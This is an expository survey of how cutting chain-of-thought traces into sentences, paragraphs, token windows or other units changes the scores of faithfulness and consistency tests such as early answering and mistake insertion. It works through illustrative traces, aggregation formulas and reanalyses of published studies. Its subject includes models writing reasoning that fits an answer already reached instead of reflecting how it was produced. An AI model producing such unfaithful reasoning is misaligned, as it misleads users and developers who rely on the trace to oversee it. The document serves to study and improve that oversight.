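# How step size changes the results of chain-of-thought faithfulness and consistency tests

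## The tests, and how a reasoning trace is cut into steps

A large language model often writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers a question. Users read the trace to find out why the model answered as it did, and developers read it to catch a model going wrong. Both rely on the trace to reflect what actually produced the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. Following earlier work, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines a faithful trace as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction".

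A trace can read well and still fail that definition, because the model may have reached its answer before writing the trace and then written steps to fit it. Closer reading will not reveal this, so researchers alter the trace and check whether the answer changes, or look for places where the trace contradicts itself.

Most such tests divide the trace into steps. Studies define a step differently; it is a sentence in some papers and a paragraph or a few pages of text in others. A cut point is the boundary between two steps, and a segmentation rule is the procedure that places the cut points. Granularity is how small the steps are, so a finer segmentation has more and shorter steps. Papers tend to describe the rule in a few lines, often in an appendix, and then report results about the model. Few studies have cut the same traces in more than one way to measure how much those results depend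 on the rule.

### Four tests on one short trace

One question Lanham and colleagues use is about an imaginary people, the Huhulians. Thirty percent of them own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model has to work out what percentage of all Huhulians have at least four. Its four-sentence trace restates the 30%, restates the 24%, multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%, and picks the option with that number.

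Early answering, also called the truncation test, cuts the trace short and asks the model to answer from what it has so far. Lanham and colleagues do this after every sentence, starting from an empty trace, and count how often the forced answer matches the answer given after the full trace. If the model already picks 7.2% after the second sentence, it did not need the written multiplication to reach that answer.

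In mistake insertion, a second model rewrites one step to contain an error, and the original model continues from there. In Lanham and colleagues' example, the error changes 24% to 20% in the Huhulian trace. The original model then arrives at 6%, which is not one of the options, and picks 4.67%. Its answer changed, so it was probably using the trace.

In the paraphrase test, Lanham and colleagues have a model reword the beginning of the trace without changing its meaning, and then the original model writes the rest. For example, "24% of those owners have at least four" might become "of every 100 owners, 24 have four sets or more". If accuracy dropped after the rewording, it would mean that the exact wording carried information that a human reader cannot see.

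In a contradiction check, a judge model looks for steps that conflict with each other or with the answer, without changing the trace. In *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), a collection of tasks about finding explanations, the judge flags a step when a later step contradicts it and the model never acknowledges the conflict. If the model corrects itself, that counts separately as backtracking. The Huhulian trace with the mistake in it is a likely candidate for a flag, since it computes 6% and then chooses 4.67%.

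None of the four tests proves that a trace is faithful. Lanham and colleagues present each of their tests as a way to rule out one kind of failure. The contradiction check is even weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a model can write consistent reasoning that had no effect on its answer. Salimi and colleagues treat traces as observable output and make no claim about the computation behind them.

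All four tests need a trace that has been divided into steps. Lanham and colleagues could easily use sentences as steps because their traces averaged four sentences, and 89% had between three and six. Traces have since become much longer. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), who developed *TRACES*, a method for stopping long traces early, found that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 14 steps per trace on grade-school arithmetic and 469 on olympiad-level problems. They also surveyed other papers and found no agreed definition of a step.

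### The segmentation rules in use

A sentence tokenizer splits text at the punctuation that ends a sentence. Lanham and colleagues used Punkt, a standard one from the software library NLTK. This works on plain prose, but a full stop does not always end a sentence. *ReGround* (2026), a study of peer reviews, reports that off-the-shelf tokenizers frequently fail on abbreviations such as "Fig." and on lists, and describes a custom splitter that does not cut after a "1." at the start of a line. Reasoning traces are full of numbered lists, so tokenizers very likely have the same trouble with them. Tokenizers can also make too few cuts. A displayed equation seldom ends in a full stop, so a tokenizer that ignores line breaks joins it to the next sentence, and it can put a whole function of computer code into a single step for the same reason.

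Belkhiter and colleagues object to treating each sentence as a step for a different reason: one move in a mathematical argument often takes several sentences. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025), a paper on selecting training data, also switched from a sentence-splitting heuristic to a model that groups sentences into logical steps.

The most common rule cuts a trace at blank lines. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses them because reasoning models produce them without prompting. The evidence that blank lines mark real steps is weaker than the rule's popularity suggests. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) adopt the rule in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* but concede that explicit validation "remains limited". Their main evidence is PRM800K, a large dataset of human judgements on newline-separated steps, in which paragraph breaks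 often seem to fall where a person would say the subgoal changes.

Splitting a trace at blank lines works badly for displayed mathematics. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows a small model simplifying one term of an expression by writing a few words of introduction, a blank line, the equation, another blank line, and so on. The rule turns this one piece of algebra into at least five steps, some of which contain only a phrase ending in a colon. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system in which several models judge a trace together, adds that blank lines can also split a code snippet or a simple list of cases in the middle. The rule also depends on the model's formatting, so a model that uses single newlines will appear to reason in very large steps.

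Cutting at every newline would fix that last problem, but it would make each line of code, line of algebra and list item a separate step. Wang and colleagues instead cut only where a blank line follows a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. This keeps most code and algebra in one piece, but it also removes many cut points.

Some traces come with their own labels, such as "Step 1" or a numbered list. Xiong and colleagues say that segments cut at such markers are often neither complete nor self-contained. Salimi and colleagues instead instruct their segmenter to follow the trace's markers wherever it has them, without merging or splitting numbered items, and to use one inferential move per step only where there are no markers. This keeps equations and code inside an item whole. But it also lets the model's own formatting determine the step size, an effect that neither paper measures.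 If one model numbers three large steps and another numbers twelve small ones, a comparison between them partly reflects how they number their steps. A numbered list may also contain alternatives rather than successive steps.

Traces can also be cut at discourse words. Gwak and colleagues try "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively" instead of blank lines. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer list, including "So", "Therefore", "Finally" and "Let me verify", and joins any piece under 100 characters to the next one. An equation usually stays with the prose that introduces it. On 545 traces from one 7-billion-parameter model answering graduate-level science questions, 91.5% of the resulting steps matched those that a stronger model, GPT-5 Mini, marked in the same text. Another 8.4% were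 too coarse, and fewer than 0.1% were too fine.

That is good agreement, but with another model's segmentation. Banfi and colleagues built the word list with help from GPT-5 Mini, so the two segmentations are not entirely independent. The list is specific to each model, and they did not try it on coding tasks, where such words may be rare. They also tried placing boundaries according to how similar neighbouring sentences were in meaning, but the cuts followed sentence length and recurring discourse words more than content, and none of the variants was stable enough to use.

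A fixed token window cuts the trace after a set number of tokens, the words or word fragments a model reads and writes, regardless of the text's content or layout. Gwak and colleagues use windows of 2,048 tokens to check their blank-line results. In *TRACES*, a blank-line step averages between 28 and 46 tokens, so one such window would hold roughly 45 to 73 of those steps. Any trace in the Lanham study would easily fit inside one window.

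A worse problem is that short windows can split an expression. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026) has a judge model check short windows of mathematics, and warns it that a window may start or stop in the middle of a number, an operator or an equation. If a window starts partway through "c + a = b", the judge may see only "a = b", which looks like an error that the reasoning model never made. Windows can split lists and code in the same way. However, this is the only rule here that gives steps of equal length.

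Researchers can also ask a second model to cut the trace into steps, but their instructions differ considerably, so this method does not follow a single rule. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) requires the model to keep the exact words of the trace but lets it decide how long each step is. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) tells the model not to separate a number from its heading, "Wait" from its clause, or an equation from the explanation of its symbols. Xiong and colleagues want each step to serve one purpose, with a new step when the work shifts, for instance from solving to checking.

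These segmenters handle equations, lists and code better than punctuation does when they follow their instructions. *SafeRBench* (2025) compared several methods on 200 traces that three experts had cut by hand. Prompted models matched the experts' cuts more closely than trained boundary classifiers did, and the open model Qwen-2.5-72B scored above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and extra cuts. But Wang and colleagues reject the approach for long traces, reporting that the cuts change from run to run and that the segmenter may modify the text.

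Changing the wording of the steps affects some tests more than others. A judge looking for contradictions may still find them after a light rewording. But early answering and mistake insertion feed the steps back to the original model, which would then be continuing from words it never wrote. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) instructs its segmenter to cut the trace faithfully, but describes the output field for each step as "what the model is doing in this exact moment", which calls for a description that would be useless for truncation.

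Finally, a study can treat the whole trace as a single step. This keeps the reasoning intact but loses most of the detail. Early answering can then only compare the answer given with the full trace to the answer given with no trace, and a contradiction check can only compare the trace with the answer.

Salimi and colleagues score both whole traces and single steps on whether the reasoning goes from evidence to explanation (1) or starts from a guess and defends it (0). A score of 0.5 means the direction is mixed or unclear, but for single steps it also covers restatements and bookkeeping, which have no direction.

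### One passage, four sets of cuts

The following trace, made up for illustration, has about 100 words if numbers and signs count as words.

> The van holds 12 crates, and each crate holds 8 lamps. The number of lamps in one full trip is:
>
> 12 × 8 = 96
>
> The shop ordered 480 lamps. Dividing the order by the load gives the number of trips:
>
> 480 / 96 = 5
>
> So the driver needs 5 trips. Each trip takes 40 minutes. That makes 200 minutes in all.
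>
> Wait, the last trip has no return leg. A return leg takes 15 minutes, so I should take that off:
>
> 200 − 15 = 185
>
> Therefore the job takes 185 minutes. That is 3 hours and 5 minutes.

| Where the rule cuts | Steps | Mean words per step | What happens to "12 × 8 = 96" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every blank line | 8 | 13 | Stands alone |
| After every full stop | 8 | 13 | Shares a step with the size of the order |
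| Before a sentence that opens with "So", "Wait" or "Therefore" | 4 | 25 | Shares a step with everything up to "480 / 96 = 5" |
| At a blank line after a full stop, as Wang and colleagues do | 2 | 51 | Shares a step with everything up to "200 minutes in all" |

All four rules agree on only one cut point, the one before "Wait", and changing the rules could remove it. If the discourse-word rule also had the 100-character minimum that Banfi and colleagues use, the 87-character step that begins with "So" would join the step after it, putting the wrong total of 200 minutes in the same step as its correction. A 2,048-token window would make the whole passage one step.

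### Number, length and placement

Changing a study's segmentation rule changes the number of steps, their length, and the chance that a cut falls inside a thought. "Step size" can refer to any of these, but they do not always change together, and a test's results may be affected by one and not the others.

Cutting a single trace into twice as many steps halves their average length. Between traces, which differ in total length, the number of steps can change greatly with much less change in their average length. For the 14-billion-parameter model in *TRACES*, traces for olympiad problems had more than thirty times as many steps as traces for grade-school arithmetic, while the average step went from 37 tokens to 28.

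Two rules can cut a trace in different places even when they give the same number of steps and the same average length. In the lamp passage, cutting at blank lines and cutting at full stops each give eight steps of the same average length, but the two rules share only one of their seven cut points. A truncation test would therefore stop the model at almost entirely different points under the two rules. The blank-line cuts sometimes fall right after a colon, just before the result of a calculation is due, and the full-stop cuts never do.

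Bad placement also comes in two forms: a step can contain two thoughts, or a thought can be split across two steps. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) has one of the few direct measurements. When 100 traces were cut into sentences instead of paragraphs, the average number of steps rose from 111.7 to 182.3, and the share of steps containing a single kind of thought rose from 73.2% to 89.0%. The finer cuts therefore separated thoughts that paragraphs had combined. This share doesn't measure how many thoughts the extra cuts split, because half a derivation still counts as a single kind of thought. The same paper notes that sentence cuts split up long derivations, which raised the share of steps in one of its categories by 6.15%.

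Merging neighbouring steps is the least disruptive way to change granularity because it adds no new cut points. *Local Causal Attribution* does this to save computation. After cutting at blank lines, it joins neighbours until no trace has more than 100 steps, so a trace of 140 becomes 60 single steps and 40 pairs. If a score changes after such a merge, new cuts in the middle of an equation cannot be the cause, whereas switching from sentences to token windows can introduce such cuts. The cap also gives longer traces coarser steps. With 400 paragraphs, each step holds four, and with 90, each holds one, so a study that compared hard problems with easy ones under this cap would be changing step size along with difficulty.

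## What the scoring formulas predict when steps get smaller

A step-by-step test produces one result per step, and researchers combine those results into a single score for the trace. They might require every step to pass, count the trace as faithful if any single step matters, take the worst pair of steps, or average the results. These rules respond differently as the number of steps grows, and we can work out how using elementary probability. The numbers below are calculated from assumed rates, not measured, unless a study is named.

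### When every step must pass

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, uses the strictest rule. An evaluator model labels each part of an output with the answer option it supports, called its stance. The output counts as consistent only if every part either keeps the stance of the part before it or identifies a specific flaw that justifies the change.

Their standard version treats the whole reasoning trace as one part, so there are few joins between parts where a check can fail. When they inject a flawed argument at the start of a trace, the full output has four parts (the injected argument, the model's own reasoning, an explanation and the answer), which makes three joins to check.

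If each check passes with probability p at any step size, independently of the others, an output with n checks passes with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.98, that is 0.94 for 3 checks and 0.55 for 30. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* reports averages of about 112 paragraphs or 182 sentences per trace. With one check per step, a trace this long passes with probability 0.10 when cut into paragraphs and 0.025 when cut into sentences. A model that fails 2% of checks can therefore pass nearly every time or almost never, depending on how many checks each output gets.

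The score falls whether or not the checks are independent, but independence determines how fast. If a finer segmentation keeps all the old checks and adds new ones, any trace that passes the larger set has also passed the smaller one. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (Zhao, 2026) uses a test where this holds exactly. Zhao stops a model after each step, samples five short completions, and computes the entropy of the five answers, which is zero when they all agree and grows as they spread out. A trace is "monotone" if the entropy never rises by more than 0.01 from one step to the next. Zhao uses this to predict whether the final answer is correct, not whether the trace is faithful, but the aggregation rule is the same.

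If we measure entropy after every sentence but keep only the readings at the ends of paragraphs, the shorter series can't rise unless the full series does. But it can miss a rise and fall inside a paragraph, so merging steps can turn a fail into a pass but never the reverse. The 0.01 tolerance can't let several tiny rises add up to a big one, because five answers can split in only a few ways, and the smallest possible rise in entropy between two such splits is about 0.10.

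Stance checks are harder to predict, because the evaluator reads different text when the steps change. Han and colleagues label reasoning that reaches no conclusion "I don't know", and treat that label like any other stance. A line such as "12 × 8 = 96" supports no answer option. If a step-by-step evaluator labelled it "I don't know", the trace would change stance at that line and again after it, and would fail unless it gave a reason for both changes. If the evaluator read the whole paragraph as one step, the same line would not cause those changes. Smaller steps can therefore lower the pass rate of each check as well as add checks.

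When Han and colleagues tried per-step checks on two models, scores fell by more than a third for one and by nearly half for the other. They call this drop "mechanical". Adding checks does lower scores mechanically, but some of the drop could also come from short steps that have no clear stance.

Neighbouring sentences usually continue the same thought, so a check between two sentences may fail less often than a check between two paragraphs. If a trace goes from 30 checks to 60, the failure rate per check would have to halve, from 2% to 1%, to keep the trace's pass probability at 0.55.

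### Failures that come in clusters

The weakest assumption in that calculation is that checks fail independently. A model that loses track of a problem will probably fail several checks in the same trace and none in its other traces. Concentrating the failures in a few traces leaves more traces without a failure.

Suppose 90% of traces are sound and pass each check with probability 0.999, while the other 10% are flawed and pass each check with probability 0.809. The average pass probability per check is still 0.98.

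| Checks per trace | Share passing if failures are independent | Share passing if failures cluster in 10% of traces |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| 112 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 182 | 0.025 | 0.75 |

Going from 112 paragraphs to 182 sentences reduces the share by three quarters in the middle column and by about 7% in the last. In the extreme case where all the checks in a trace pass or fail together, the share stays at 0.98 however finely the trace is divided. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a study reports only an average pass rate per check.

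*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) reproduces Zhao's study with four models and gives enough detail to check the independence assumption. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, 730 traces had no rise in entropy, 419 had one, 113 had two and 34 had three or more. The median trace had five entropy readings, and so four comparisons between consecutive readings. If the same number of rises had been spread at random over four comparisons per trace, about 54% of traces would have had none, compared with the actual 56%.

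So the rises hardly cluster here, and treating them as independent is a decent approximation for this test on short traces. We can infer little from this about traces with a hundred steps, or about stance checks, where an uncertain model might well switch stance repeatedly.

Counting the failures avoids the collapse, because a count can still separate traces when almost none are free of failures. At a 2% failure rate, the expected number of failures is 0.6 for 30 checks and 3.6 for 182. Cochran found this with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on the larger model's output. Only 1.3% of its GSM8K traces were monotone, too few to be useful, but the number of rises still predicted which answers were correct. However, a raw count grows with the number of steps, so counts must be divided by the number of checks before they can be compared between segmentations.

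### When one step is enough

Other scores count a trace as faithful if any of its steps affects the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) makes the model forget one sentence at a time and checks whether its answer ever changes.

If each step has an independent probability q of flipping the answer, a trace with n steps counts as faithful with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.2, that probability is 0.59 for four steps and 0.83 for eight. Splitting a trace into smaller steps therefore makes a model look more faithful under this rule, whereas it made the model look less consistent under the every-step rule.

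But q is unlikely to stay fixed, because half a step contains less to forget. If cutting each of the four steps in two lowers q from 0.2 to about 0.106, the score stays at 0.59. If q falls to 0.05, the score drops to 0.34. q could plausibly fall that far when the two halves overlap in content, because a model that has lost one half can recover the point from the other. Tutek and colleagues found that the answer changed more often when the unlearning was stronger. That fits the idea that removing less has less effect, although they varied the strength of the unlearning and not the length of the steps.

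Accidental flips don't necessarily become less likely as steps get smaller. Tutek and colleagues checked whether forgetting a step also changed the model's answers to other questions from the same dataset. For LLaMA-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, 1.7% of those answers changed. If each step had the same 1.7% chance of accidentally flipping the answer under test, about 7% of four-step traces and 40% of thirty-step traces would count as faithful by accident. Some of the changes to other answers may not be accidents, since a forgotten fact can matter to more than one question. Still, any fixed rate of noise per step will raise an any-step score as the number of steps grows, even if the meaningful flips cancel out.

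### The worst pair of steps

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a set of automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning, measures self-consistency by comparing every step with every earlier one. A classifier estimates the probability that the two steps in each pair contradict each other, and the score is one minus the highest of these probabilities. Golovneva and colleagues reason that a contradiction anywhere undermines the whole argument.

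A trace with n steps has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of steps. Four sentences make 6 pairs, 112 paragraphs make 6,216, and 182 sentences make 16,471. Going from 112 paragraphs to 182 sentences increases the number of steps by 63% and the number of pairs by 165%.

With this many comparisons, even a very good classifier will make mistakes. Suppose it wrongly reports a strong contradiction for one harmless pair in 10,000, independently each time. A four-sentence trace would almost never get a false alarm, but the 112-paragraph trace would get at least one with probability 0.46, and the 182-sentence trace with probability 0.81. Because the score depends only on the highest value, a single false alarm is enough to make it wrong.

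How fast the number of comparisons grows depends on which comparisons a test makes. Another score from Golovneva and colleagues compares each step with each sentence of the question. For a five-sentence question, that means 560 comparisons when the steps are paragraphs and 910 when they are sentences, the same 63% increase as in the number of steps. The number of comparisons between neighbouring steps, like those in *RFEval*, grows at the same slower rate.

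More pairs don't guarantee a lower score, because the texts in the pairs change too. When two contradictory statements are in the same step, they aren't compared with each other, so the contradiction can be missed. Splitting the step between them can reveal the contradiction and correctly lower the score. But splitting can also lower the score wrongly by removing context. For example, "x = 3" and "x = 5" look contradictory as separate steps, but are compatible if the trace introduced them as two cases. Someone would have to read the pair with the highest contradiction probability to tell which had happened.

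### Averages

Averages change when some kinds of step are split more than others, though they don't collapse or saturate as steps multiply. For example, a 100-word trace might have one 60-word paragraph of derivation and four 10-word paragraphs of remarks. If each paragraph is a step, derivation makes up 20% of the steps. Splitting only the derivation into six 10-word sentences raises its share to six steps out of ten, or 60%. Weighting steps by length gives 60% in both cases.

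*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* reports a small example of this. When steps were sentences instead of paragraphs, the share of steps that organise information fell by 3.34%, which the paper attributes to such steps often taking a whole paragraph. Most other shares changed less, so an average can stay fairly stable when a change of segmentation affects all kinds of step about equally.

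Length weighting removes the problem only if each word keeps its label when steps are split. If a paragraph contains both derivation and checking and the judge has to pick one label, all its words get that label. Splitting the paragraph in two will then change the result, whether or not the average is weighted by length.

*ROSCOE* includes both designs. Its "Faithfulness-Step" score is a plain average over steps. Despite the name, it measures how closely the steps match the wording of the question, not faithfulness in the sense used for the other tests. "Faithfulness-Token" adds a similar value for each token to the same average. If each word is one token, a 100-word trace has 100 token values, plus 5 step values when cut into five steps or 10 when cut into ten. The step values are only 5% or 9% of the values averaged, so moving the cuts can't change the score much.

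### One trace, cut into sentences and paragraphs

In early answering, the model has to answer from a truncated trace. Lanham and colleagues plot how often this answer matches the final one at each cut point, and use the area over the curve as the score. A high score means that answers from truncated traces seldom match the final one, so the model was probably relying on the later steps.

They calculate this area separately for traces of each length, then weight each length by its share of the traces. Every trace therefore counts equally, whether it has three sentences or six, but step size can still change the area for each trace.

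Suppose a trace has 12 equally long sentences, in 4 paragraphs of 3. The forced answer differs from the final answer for the empty trace and after each of the first six sentences, then matches it from sentence 7 on. With a cut after every sentence, the first match is at 7/12 of the trace. With a cut after every paragraph, the test checks the answer only after sentences 3, 6, 9 and 12, so the first match is at 9/12.

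The area calculation sets the match to 0 or 1 at each cut point and joins the points with straight lines (the trapezoid rule). With sentence cuts, the line rises from 0 to 1 between sentences 6 and 7, so the area over the curve is 6.5/12, or 0.54. With paragraph cuts, it rises between sentences 6 and 9, so the area is 7.5/12, or 0.625. By either measure, paragraph cuts make the model appear to rely on its trace for longer.

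Paragraph cuts make the area less precise without pushing it in one direction, but they can delay the first match and never make it earlier. If the forced answer had started to match after sentence 8 or 9 instead of 7, the paragraph results would have been the same, while the sentence cuts would have given areas of 0.625 and 0.71. Averaged over the three positions, the sentence and paragraph areas agree, but paragraph cuts put the first match one sentence later.

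Suppose the forced answer differs from the final answer once more, after sentence 10, and then returns to it. Some studies would place the commitment point, where the model has settled on its answer, after the last such change.

| | Sentence cuts | Paragraph cuts |
|---|---|---|
| First match | 7/12 | 9/12 |
| Commitment after the last change | 11/12 | 9/12 |
| Area over the curve | 0.625 | 0.625 |

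Paragraph cuts miss the change after sentence 10. They place the first match later than sentence cuts do and the last change earlier, while the area happens to stay the same. The claim "finer cuts show that models commit earlier" would therefore be true if commitment is measured by the first match and false if it is measured by the last change, even though the trace and forced answers are the same.

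The definitions behave like two of the aggregation rules above. With more cut points, a first match is more likely to come early because it needs only one agreeing answer, while commitment after the last change is more likely to come late because every later answer must agree. Suppose a trace settles halfway through, but each forced answer after that has a 2% chance of differing by accident. With 112 paragraphs, there are 55 later cut points before the end, and the probability that at least one answer differs is 0.67. With 182 sentences, there are 90, and the probability is 0.84.

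Step size also limits how high the area can go. Agreement is always 1 at the full trace, so even if every earlier answer differs from the final one, the line rises from 0 to 1 over the last step. The highest possible area with n equal steps is therefore 1 − 1/(2n), or 0.96 for twelve sentences and 0.875 for four paragraphs. If the whole trace is a single step, the area is 0.5 when the model gives a different answer without the trace and 0 when it gives the same one.

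The example also assumes sentences of equal length. If the first seven had 20 words each and the last five had 7 each, the first match would come after 7/12 of the sentences but 80% of the words. A study measuring position in steps and one measuring it in words would then report different results for that trace, even though both found the first match after the same sentence.

### When a ranking of models survives

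Absolute scores depend on step size, but in many studies the ranking of models matters more. Suppose two models always have the same number of checks and pass each one independently, one with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.98. Under the every-step rule, the better model scores higher at any number of checks, though the gap grows and then shrinks. The scores are 0.97 and 0.94 with 3 checks, 0.74 and 0.55 with 30, and 0.16 and 0.03 with 182.

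The better model can fall behind if it writes more steps. If it writes 100 steps and the other model writes 30, with one check per step, the better model passes on 37% of its traces and the worse one on 55%. At these per-step rates, the better model falls behind once it writes about twice as many steps as the other. Treating each trace as a single block, with three checks for both models, would put the better model back in front. The any-step rule has the opposite bias and favours whichever model writes more steps, even if each of its steps matters less.

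Adjusting for trace length appears to reverse the ranking of two models in Cochran's data. On GSM8K, 69.3% of Mistral-7B's traces were monotone, against 56.3% of Qwen's, but Mistral's median trace had only three entropy readings and Qwen's had five. That gives two comparisons between consecutive readings for Mistral and four for Qwen. If the comparisons are independent, Mistral's traces pass about 83% of them and Qwen's about 87%. This estimate is rough because it uses one median per model to represent traces of many lengths. Cochran also warns that short traces inflate the monotone share and that the share is not directly comparable between models.

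Length does not explain the whole difference. The distilled R1 model had a median of eight readings per trace, which gives seven comparisons. At Qwen's rate, about 37% of its traces would be monotone, but only 1.3% were. Cochran suggests that the study's 600-token limit, which cut off many of this model's traces before they reached an answer, may also have contributed.

Splitting every model's reasoning into finer steps would still have left Qwen with at least three times as many steps as Mistral. Cochran split at blank lines, which gave a median of 2 steps for Mistral and 7 for Qwen, and found that splitting at every newline would have given 8 and 25.

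One remedy is to fix the number of steps. The 100-step cap in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* partly does this, but the model that writes more then has longer steps. If longer steps hide contradictions, or if removing them has a larger effect, the comparison would still favour one model because of its step length. Rankings are most reliable when the models have similar numbers of steps and the steps are of similar length.

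Changing the step size could reverse the order of two models even if both write the same number of steps of the same length, because their failures may occur at different scales. Suppose one model tends to contradict itself within a paragraph and the other between distant paragraphs. A test with paragraph-sized steps will miss most of the first model's contradictions and catch the second's, while a test with sentence-sized steps would catch both.

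Formatting alone can also make one model rank above another. Suppose two models write the same 12 sentences and settle on their answers after sentence 7, but one puts a blank line after every sentence and the other after every third. Cutting at blank lines puts the first match at 7/12 for the first model and 9/12 for the second, so the second seems to depend more on its written reasoning. Cutting after every sentence puts the first match at 7/12 for both.

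## Experiments that truncate the trace and ask for an early answer

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues ran their early-answering test on a 175-billion-parameter model trained to be a helpful assistant. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions, on subjects from school science to algebra, and sampled 100 traces for each question. Models now write far longer traces, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the experiment shows how much detail a test loses when a trace has only a few steps.

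The area over the curve was 0.44 for AQuA (algebra word problems) and 0.26 for LogiQA (logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam). For the other six tasks it ranged from 0.02 to 0.12, and ARC Easy (easy science questions) was the lowest. The model seemed to rely on its written reasoning for the algebra problems and hardly at all for the easy science questions.

### Four-sentence traces

A four-sentence trace has three sentence breaks, so the test can force an early answer only after the first, second or third sentence. If the model settles on its answer anywhere in the second sentence, the forced answer first matches the final answer at the cut after that sentence.

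Cut points also fall at different percentages in traces of different lengths. A three-sentence trace has them at 33% and 67% of its sentences, and a five-sentence trace at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. If we pooled all the traces and grouped the results into bins ten percentage points wide, the bin from 20% to 29% would contain only four- and five-sentence traces, and the next bin only three- and six-sentence traces. If the model settled on its answer later for questions that needed six sentences, the curve could dip between the two bins even though the model's answer had not changed within any trace. Lanham and colleagues avoided such artifacts by plotting each trace length separately.

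Separate plots for traces of different lengths don't make the steps smaller. On AQuA, the forced answer seldom matched the final one before the last two steps, but two steps are two thirds of a three-sentence trace and one third of a six-sentence trace. In the Huhulian trace, the last two sentences multiply the percentages and name the option. Joining them into one step would change "the last two steps" to "the last step", even though the model behaved the same way.

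We can check part of the ranking at the coarsest step size, where the whole trace is a single step. The area is then half the share of questions on which the trace changes the answer. Lanham and colleagues report that share as more than 60% for AQuA and less than 10% for each of the three lowest-scoring tasks, so the single-step area would be above 0.30 for AQuA and below 0.05 for the other three. AQuA's large lead over them therefore doesn't depend on cutting the trace at sentences. The order of the tasks in the middle is much less certain, because MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA scored 0.12, 0.12 and 0.11, and a small change in the cuts could rearrange them.

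### Subquestions as steps

Step size becomes a bigger problem when a study compares formats with different natural units. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares ordinary reasoning with two formats that break a question into subquestions. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes and answers the subquestions in one continuous text. In factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a fresh context, without seeing the original question, and then uses those answers to choose an option.

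"Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning" tested one model on 1,200 questions from four datasets and calculated the area over the curve on a scale from 0 to 100. Ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning scored 10.8, chain-of-thought decomposition 11.7 and factored decomposition 20.5. The paper concluded that the model relies more on its written reasoning under factored decomposition.

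The paper gives a sentence as an example of a step in ordinary reasoning. For both kinds of decomposition, a step is a subquestion together with its answer. In one printed example, the question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The trace has one subquestion about when The Shins formed, answered with 1996, and another about when Paramore formed, answered with 2004. That makes two steps, but a sentence tokenizer would split the same text into four.

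Merging equal steps in pairs can at most double the area. The trapezoid rule adds up the mismatches at the cut points, weighting each by the length of a step (and the first by half that). Merging removes every second reading and doubles the weight of the rest. The area doubles when the model gives a different answer without the trace but gives the final answer from the first sentence onward. With four sentences, such a trace has an area of 0.125, and merging the sentences into two pairs raises it to 0.25. For a trace that settles only at the end, merging lowers the area from 0.875 to 0.75.

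Doubling the score for ordinary reasoning would give 21.6, more than factored decomposition scored, so based on the arithmetic alone, larger steps could account for the whole gain. But the score would fully double only if every mismatch occurred at a truncation point that remains after the steps are merged, which is unlikely across 1,200 questions.

The scores are also evidence against that explanation. The step unit changes between ordinary reasoning and chain-of-thought decomposition, and that move added only 0.9 of the 9.7 points. The other 8.8 came from moving to factored decomposition, which also uses pairs as steps. Most of the gain therefore probably came from answering the subquestions in separate contexts. However, the larger unit could have raised the score while the new format lowered it, leaving a small net change. Factored decomposition may also have produced a different number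 of pairs from chain-of-thought decomposition, or pairs of a different length. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also averaged over traces of different lengths and tasks, a kind of mixing that Lanham and colleagues avoided in their plots.

In the paper's mistake-insertion test, the final answer changed for 9.6% of questions with ordinary reasoning, 28.7% with chain-of-thought decomposition and 33.6% with factored decomposition. Of the 24-point gain, 19 points appear between ordinary reasoning and chain-of-thought decomposition, where the unit changes from a sentence to a subquestion and its answer. A mistake in a subquestion and its answer can spoil half of a two-step trace, whereas a mistake in one sentence of an ordinary trace usually affects a smaller share. Unequal units could explain much more of this gain than of the truncation gain, but measuring how much would require a test that divides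 all three formats into steps of the same size.

### A sudden jump in confidence

Long traces can be cut in many more places. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) split traces from three open-weight models at sentence-ending punctuation. The questions came from two sets of competition mathematics problems, one of logic puzzles and one of graduate-level science questions. After every sentence, they closed the model's thinking section, added a phrase asking for a final answer, and recorded the answer and the model's confidence in it.

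Scalena and colleagues define the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest rise in confidence. Unlike the first match and the last change, this boundary depends on the size of a rise, not on when the answers agree. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest rise was a median of 4.6 times the second largest across 3,119 traces. They conclude that the model usually goes from no firm guess to its final answer in a single sentence.

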